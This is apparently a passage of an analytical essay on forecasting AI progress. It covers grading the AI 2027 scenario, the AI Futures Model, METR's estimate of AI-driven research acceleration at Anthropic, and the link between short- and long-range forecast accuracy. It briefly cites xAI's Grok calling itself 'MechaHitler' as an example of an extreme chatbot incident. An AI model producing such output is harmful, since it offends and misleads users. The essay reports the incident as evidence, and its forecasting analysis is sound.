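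Another reader of Alexander's review doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's conclusion. The reader argued that if her first result had been 2030, a date most people would have found absurd at the time, she might have reconsidered other inputs until the answer looked reasonable. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had used the one suitable study available and most of her other inputs turned out well. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had moved her median ten years earlier through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had room to adjust the result. Neither accused her of adjusting it deliberately.

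## Testing a model's path: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Cotra's model used a handful of inputs to reach a date, so people who wanted to test it looked at the inputs. *AI 2027* can be checked against events, because it describes AI progress in stages from 2025 to the end of 2027, with figures for benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power. Readers could start comparing within months. For a year and a half, events seemed to run somewhat behind the story. Then, in November 2026, an outside evaluation of the AI company Anthropic suggested that events had moved ahead of the story on one central measure.

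### The Metaculus series

In June 2025, two months after the scenario appeared, Metaculus opened a series of questions about it. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced three themes in *Forecast AI 2027*: what AI systems can do, the race between the United States and China, and growing government oversight. The scenario's authors advised Metaculus on the questions, and users could suggest others. By July 2026, Metaculus listed 16 questions in the series.

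Advice from the authors makes question writers less likely to misread the scenario. It also gives the authors some influence over which claims get tested, and they might unintentionally favour the safer ones. Suggestions from people who doubt the scenario can correct for this.

Until a question resolves, the series compares the scenario only with a crowd's expectations. The authors have meanwhile published their own verdicts on several claims that fit the three themes:

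| Theme | Claim in *AI 2027* | Authors' verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Race | Other companies trail the leader by 3 to 9 months in late 2025 | The top US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Race | China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right, with a gap of roughly seven months |
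| Government | China's government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | Apparently not |

Some of these claims are easier to turn into platform questions than others. A question on the SWE-bench claim needs little more than a leaderboard and a date. For the gap with China, a question could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Forecasters could estimate how many months before 1 July 2026 a US model first matched the score of the best Chinese model released by that date. The claim about China's government is harder to turn into a question. Forecasters could predict whether the government will announce, before a set date, that at least two of the country's five largest AI developers must pool their computing power. That wording would miss a secret order or informal pressure with the same effect.

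### The pace ratio

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast events had moved relative to the story. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. If reality has reached a level that the story also reaches, the calculation needs only the dates:

pace = time the story took ÷ time reality took

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June. The rise took six months in reality and two in the scenario, which gives a pace of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A ratio over such a short period is fragile, because moving the scenario's June date by one month would change it to 0.17 or 0.5.

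Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 percentage points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose by 2.5 points.

The grade for time horizons depended on which version of the prediction the AI Futures Project used. According to the group, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the group had originally published a graph with an incorrect curve, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

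Even the better of the two grades is weak evidence about the hardest part of the prediction, because the predicted curve steepens over time. Real progress can match it for the first year and then fall far behind. The same kind of run reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The longest published horizon on 8 May 2026 was 3.1 hours, which would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of the year.

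The authors averaged the measures by category and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than capabilities. That is a sensible reason, but the choice has a large effect on the date. The story's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If the pace stays constant:

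start of takeoff = April 2025 + 21 months ÷ pace

| Pace | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average of the categories | April 2028 |
| 0.65 | Authors' overall grade in February 2026 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the individual predictions | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of the individual predictions | May 2027 |

The pace may not stay constant either. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Using their newer model to account for this, they put the start of takeoff in mid-2028.

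In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their post that new data put the pace nearer 75%. The full regrade followed in August, with a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from the change of method, because the group dropped predictions it considered out of date. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses. Separating the effect of faster progress from that of an easier test would require grading the February list again with August's data.

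### An independent tracker and the risks of self-grading

A reader with no connection to the authors has followed 53 predictions from the scenario for about a year. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the reader approves each change of status by hand. In spring 2026 the tracker showed:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
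| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows make up 51% of the list. Their share rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. Anyone who quotes one of these percentages needs to say which predictions it covers.

The tracker also shows a difference that a single pace ratio hides: most of the capability predictions were behind schedule, while several about security and government were ahead of it. For example, the story's AI becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

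The tracker broadly agrees with the authors, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its maintainer uses the authors' grades as one of several reference points. Counting predictions also gives easy and difficult ones equal weight. For example, one passage describes how companies train models to follow a written specification, and the authors admitted when grading it that it was already true when they published it.

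The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, so it had to decide what its own wording meant. It had predicted that extreme incidents, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would stop unless a user had prompted the behaviour. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed. The group called this a potential counterexample but left it unclear whether it should count. It also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result, so others can challenge the grades.

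The risk is greatest where the authors estimate the outcome as well as predict it. No public source records how much AI speeds up software research, so they relied on their own judgement. By February they had lowered their estimate for early 2025 so much that their estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to their original one for the start of the story. A critic noted that, by the authors' own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The speedup was among the measures furthest behind schedule in February, but by November the authors thought it was ahead.

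### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates many possible futures instead of describing one, and it divides each into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model starts with a guess of how long a time horizon the Automated Coder would need, then extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. It then calculates when that much will be available. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

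The second stage concerns "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human AI researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

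In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. New ideas get harder to find, but AI also gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. In other runs, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power. The AI Futures Model says that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

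With median inputs, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted 2032. The group attributed most of the difference to better modeling of AI research automation, which lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. This change in the equations shifted the group's views more than any new evidence did. No prediction about the speedup had failed, so the later date rested on a theoretical argument that events could still prove wrong.

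Kokotajlo mostly went with the model, although its later dates conflicted with his intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away. Lifland thought the model might still be too fast. He set his own median at mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

### What moved the forecasts in 2026

The authors then revised their forecasts towards earlier dates three times in a year. The first two revisions concerned mainly the Automated Coder:

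| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster time horizons and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of coding speedup and revenue |

In April the AI Futures Project based its new forecast mostly on METR's time horizons and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs. It also cited the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The project also used the 65% pace grade, since at that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. The new forecast therefore relied partly on the project's own grading of its old scenario, and any leniency in that grading would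 carry over into the forecast.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less sure that time horizons were the right guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they noted that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

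In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Going from 2 to 20 requires log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

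The present uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had shown it rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. If the present uplift is 1.2, the same formula predicts the Automated Coder in May 2029. If it is 4 and doubles every 3.5 months, a rate estimated from the surveys after correcting for an unusually strong model, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2027. Even if the formula is right, the evidence then available allowed a range of about two years.

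All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which gave him some confidence because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But he guessed all the inputs himself, with the same recent progress in mind. The AI Futures Project also conceded that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs. Agreement between the methods is therefore a weaker check than agreement between independent forecasters.

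The August forecasts also included full distributions. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. These distributions were already on the model's website, with a date, when METR published its findings less than three months later.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI was already speeding up AI research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation,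 staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

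Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case most of the acceleration would be real.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

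Lifland and colleagues combined these findings into a single number and estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure:

speed due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speed − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Other values that METR considered possible lead to quite different answers. The last column shows what happens if AI caused only half of the acceleration:

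| Total speed | Due to AI, at 80% | Due to AI, at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Three of the eight results in the table fall within that range. If the central estimate is right, the speedup is well above what Greenblatt expected, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out his range.

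A speed of 1.7 or 2 would require the company's researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If each normally supplies half, and training runs keep growing at their usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Because researchers also need computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour in the simple economic model Cotra uses, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. She settles on a range of four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the present figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

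Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of METR's case. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in edits "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. The redacted evidence would not settle every question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

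Anthropic's August statements show how much a public summary can leave out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company described AI in its public risk report as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

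### Keeping only the runs that match

Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the group's three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. The authors also estimated that 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the original scenario had come closer on this measure than the model that replaced it. The December revision had moved the dates later mainly because the authors came to expect less speedup before full automation, and METR's estimate suggests that this correction was a mistake.

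Lifland and colleagues did not have time to rebuild the model, so they kept its equations and input distributions, ran the simulations, and discarded every run that did not match the acceleration they had inferred from METR's report. The remaining runs gave a new forecast. This method, called rejection sampling, applies Bayes' theorem to a simulation.

An invented set of 1,000 runs shows how it works:

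| Kind of run | Runs | Runs with a speed of 1.7 | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 700 | 0 | 2032 |
| Middle | 250 | 10 | 2029 |
| Fast | 50 | 30 | 2027 |

Only 40 runs match the observation, and 30 of them are fast, so filtering moves the median from 2032 to 2027. The equations haven't changed, but most of the remaining runs use inputs that seemed unlikely beforehand.

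A strict filter treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose instead that the estimate could be wrong, and that each run without a speed of 1.7 is a tenth as likely to lead to it as a run with that speed. The analyst then keeps every run but gives those without that speed a tenth of the weight of the others. The slow runs count as 70, the middle ones as 34 and the fast ones as 32. Slow runs make up just over half of the total, so the median is still 2032. When an estimate is as uncertain as METR's, the way the filter handles error can affect the result as much as the estimate does.

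The real filter gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, only three months after the post. When the authors also required a speed of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most runs that matched only the November figure were accelerating faster than the two figures together imply. The authors compared the results with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
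|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

All the authors now thought that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these changes.

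Filtering cannot show that the equations were right. A result that every author had given less than a 4% chance may mean that an input was far from its median, or that the model lacks some important process. Filtering assumes the first explanation. It also relies on runs with inputs from the edges of their distributions, where the authors probably had the least evidence for their guesses. The authors also looked for faults in the model, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. The filtered model's match with METR's estimate does not count as a successful prediction, because the authors chose the surviving runs to fit that estimate.

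METR's finding is also more informative about the model's first two stages than about its third. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He now considers the first link much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back research later. If AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, then something else made progress easier, and the third link must be stronger. He therefore updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

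### Could a platform have asked the question?

The most important test of the AI Futures Model so far came from evaluators with special access, not from a platform question. The authors had published their August distributions in advance, which is a large part of pre-registration. But they had not said which measurement would count, and they converted METR's findings into the figure of 1.7 only after reading them. A platform question written in August could have specified the measurement and the threshold.

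Anthropic had already written a definition that such a question could use. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for faster progress. Anthropic meets it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A platform could have asked whether Anthropic would announce before a certain date that it had met this threshold.

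The answer would have depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to disclose. In the week of METR's report, the company wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thought the company had probably crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A question that closed at the end of October would have resolved No, although the people with the best outside access doubted that No was the true answer.

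Public benchmark scores would have removed the company's discretion, but they leave out its unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

The remaining option was to ask about the evaluation itself:

> Before 1 January 2027, will an independent evaluator publish a main estimate that a leading AI company is improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as before AI contributed much to the work? The evaluator must have access to the company's internal data and conclude that AI probably caused most of the increase. If no evaluator with this access publishes an estimate, the question is void.

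METR's report would probably have resolved this question as Yes. Without the words "main estimate", a critic could point to the figure of 1.4 and argue for No. The question could still have failed if Anthropic had refused access or redacted the conclusion as well as the evidence. A company that expected an awkward result would have had some reason to do either.

A crowd forecast on this question would also have shown whether the AI Futures Model did worse than the crowd. Greenblatt's expectations were also too low, and METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, but neither had answered this question.

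## Whether near-term accuracy supports long-range forecasts

METR's assessment tested the AI Futures Model on one quantity in one month, but most people who consult such a model care about its headline date, which is further ahead. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* noted that forecasters in a 2025 survey had been about right on AI benchmark scores, and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. It said this would "naively indicate" that AI was roughly on track for 2030.

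The inference is only as good as three premises:

- The near-term and long-range predictions depend on the same inputs.
- Near-term results measure those inputs precisely enough to rule out very different headline dates.
- Whatever drives AI progress now will keep working in the same way until the headline date.

### Inputs that early results don't test

Most timelines models only partly satisfy the premise about shared inputs. In the benchmark-gaps method behind *AI 2027*, time horizons first grow to a certain length, and AI must then close several gaps before it becomes a superhuman coder. The central estimates are about 18 months for the first stage and about 24 for the gaps, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would therefore test less than half of the predicted time to a superhuman coder.

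The uncertainty of each stage matters more than its length. Suppose the date of human-level AI depends on an early stage with a standard deviation of one year and an independent later stage with a standard deviation of three years. The standard deviation of the total is:

√(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 years

If early results removed all the uncertainty about the first stage, the standard deviation would fall only from 3.2 years to 3.

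Before writing any questions, a modeller can estimate how much an early answer would narrow the forecast by measuring the correlation between the intermediate quantity it resolves and the headline date across many simulated runs. The square of the correlation is roughly the share of the variance in the date that the early answer could remove. In this example the correlation is 0.32, so the share is about 10%. The share would be much higher for an input that affects every stage, such as the growth of effective compute.

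### Curves that agree for a year

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines models behind *AI 2027*. One objection was that many curves fit the past data. For example, titotal fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's time horizons for 11 AI systems. The two formulas fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With six curves, each based on a plausible assumption about which data to trust, titotal got dates for the superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never.

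The critique also attacked the authors' own accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

time to an infinite horizon = t₁ ÷ (1 − d)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon reaches infinity in 45 months. The formula doesn't include the present horizon, so an AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that started with 15 minutes. titotal thought this suggested that the curve was wrong.

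In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project agrees that many lines fit the data. It corrected the mistakes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found, and made a few small changes of its own. These revisions moved Lifland's median arrival date for the superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of its arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

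But they kept the accelerating curve. They replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it makes the forecast depend on doubling times at levels of ability that no AI has yet reached.

The AI Futures Project bases its case for accelerating growth in time horizons on two theoretical arguments more than on past data. First, METR measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, the project argues that going from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years depends mostly on general skills such as planning and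 correcting mistakes, while going from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge. General skills carry over from one long task to another, so the project expects progress in them to come more suddenly, which would make later doublings faster. It originally gave acceleration a 45% weight and now thinks the weight should have been higher.

These arguments support acceleration at some point, but they don't show when it becomes noticeable. Lifland tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers implied. He got about 0.93 when comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 0.7 when comparing weeks with years.

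Past data can help a little. When titotal ran the model backwards, the accelerating curve matched earlier AI systems poorly. It matched much better after the authors fixed a bug, but they admitted this was luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publication.

A simple example shows why early data do so little to settle the dispute. Two curves start at a horizon of one hour, and the first doubling takes four months on both. On the steady curve, every later doubling also takes four months. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

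| Months from start | Steady: doublings | Steady: horizon | Accelerating: doublings | Accelerating: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 8 hours | 3.4 | 10 hours |
| 18 | 4.5 | 23 hours | 5.7 | 51 hours |
| 24 | 6 | 64 hours | 8.7 | 415 hours |
| 36 | 9 | 512 hours | about 22 | about 3.8 million hours |

After three years, one curve reaches about a quarter of a working year, while the accelerating curve reaches about 1,900 working years and becomes infinite four months later.

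Suppose each forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, about the size of METR's recent measurement error. After 12 months, a result exactly on the accelerating curve would favour that curve by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1. The ratio would be 2 to 1 after 18 months and 38 to 1 after 24 months. Accuracy in the first year therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either curve, but a second-year result could be strong evidence and would still come before the dates of the curves' most extreme predictions.

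A supporter of steady growth could also adjust the doubling time. A steady curve that doubles every 3.5 months reaches 3.4 doublings after a year, the same as the accelerating curve. If the supporter switches to this curve after seeing the first year's result, the ratio after 24 months falls from 38 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

People who agree that progress is accelerating can still disagree about dates. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 7% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon after a year is less than 0.15 doublings lower, a difference METR couldn't detect. But the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months instead of 40.

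### Trends that may not last

Measurements from 2026 cover only that year's AI development, so a forecast that matches them may still be wrong about later years. One of titotal's six curves rises exponentially at first and then levels off, and in its early years nobody could distinguish it from a curve that keeps rising. Progress can also speed up, as it did in 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster.

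A forecaster's short record of success is weak evidence of how long a trend will last. Suppose one model assumes a 5% chance each year that the trend will break, and another assumes 15%. The chance of two years without a break is 90% in the first model and 72% in the second, so two such years favour the first by only 1.25 to 1. Yet the chance of ten years without a break is 60% in the first model and 20% in the second.

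Knowing what causes a trend gives forecasters a better reason to expect it to continue. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of computing power contain useful information because the economics of hardware drives the trend. Knowing the cause can also reveal a limit to the trend. For instance, a modeller who knows that investors pay for larger training runs can estimate when those runs would cost more than investors could afford.

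### Accurate forecasters and their long-range views

Researchers have also looked for a link between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term judgement. If the two are closely linked, the most accurate short-term forecasters might agree more closely about the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants had also forecast some of Cotra's inputs, included both short-term and long-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that resolved first.

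Participants underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
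| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress in general would have affected all four results. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, a rough correction reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

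This is evidence against choosing whom to trust about 2100 by their score on such questions, but it is weaker evidence about AI timelines. The resolved questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, and the long-term questions asked about catastrophes, not about when AI would reach some ability. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the hydrogen one, and averaging the scores hides that difference. The participants also had similar scores, so there was little variation in accuracy to compare with their views on risk.

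Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. A forecaster can therefore get a good short-term score by assuming that trends will continue, so the score doesn't show that the forecaster knows when they will end.

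### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The survey behind the "on track for 2030" remark, run by the AI Digest, asked more directly about AI. It had 421 participants, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compared with the outcomes as follows:

| Quantity | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
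|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

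The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because many people made their predictions after OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model partway through the survey.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their average score on the questions about AI research was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others (higher is better). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39) and was small relative to the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2.

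One possible reason is that high forecasts did well on Cybench but badly on SWE-bench Verified, where progress was slower than the median forecast. The survey also had few participants with very late dates. It compared people who expected human-level AI around 2028 with people who mostly expected it in the 2030s, so it provides little evidence about someone who expects it in 2070. Two people can also predict the same benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores mean, as the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize shows.

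The survey therefore offers little support for 2030 in particular. The participants' benchmark forecasts were good, but people who predicted later dates made equally good ones.

### Forecasts over decades

The most direct evidence would come from people who made both short and long forecasts long enough ago to check. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such records for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that we can learn very little from past exercises.

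Many old forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 study predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, but they usually came without a probability, so nobody could judge the forecasters' calibration. Few of the studies included a simple baseline, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check their answers.

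Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. Most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran for only one to six months, but in an earlier project he had asked political experts about events up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock had not yet published results for those longest forecasts when Muehlhauser wrote, and some were not due until 2022.

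*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose events that are rare but not impossible, and compared specialists in each subject with other well-informed people.

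On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the non-specialists 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat forecasts based on the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the non-specialists' 0.092. Both groups' accuracy declined over longer periods, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

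This gives some support to inferring long-range accuracy from short-range accuracy, because accuracy lasted longer in the subject where expertise already helped with short-range forecasts. But the comparison covers only two subjects. There were 13 participants in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, participants had to answer quickly and in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. A single event could also have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

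Borders and nuclear arsenals also change slowly, so the researchers thought a 25-year forecast might be accurate. Small errors can grow much more when the quantity being forecast doubles every few months.

### From forecasters to models

Evidence about forecasters is only indirect evidence about models. A person can predict next year's benchmarks by extending a trend line and estimate the date of human-level AI by a different method. Their accuracy on the first task is then no evidence of their accuracy on the second. In a timelines model, equations link the near-term measurements to the long-range forecast. If the time horizon is twice as long as expected, the model calculates how that changes the date it forecasts. The lack of correlation in the tournament doesn't show that this calculation is wrong, although the calculation is only as good as the equations.

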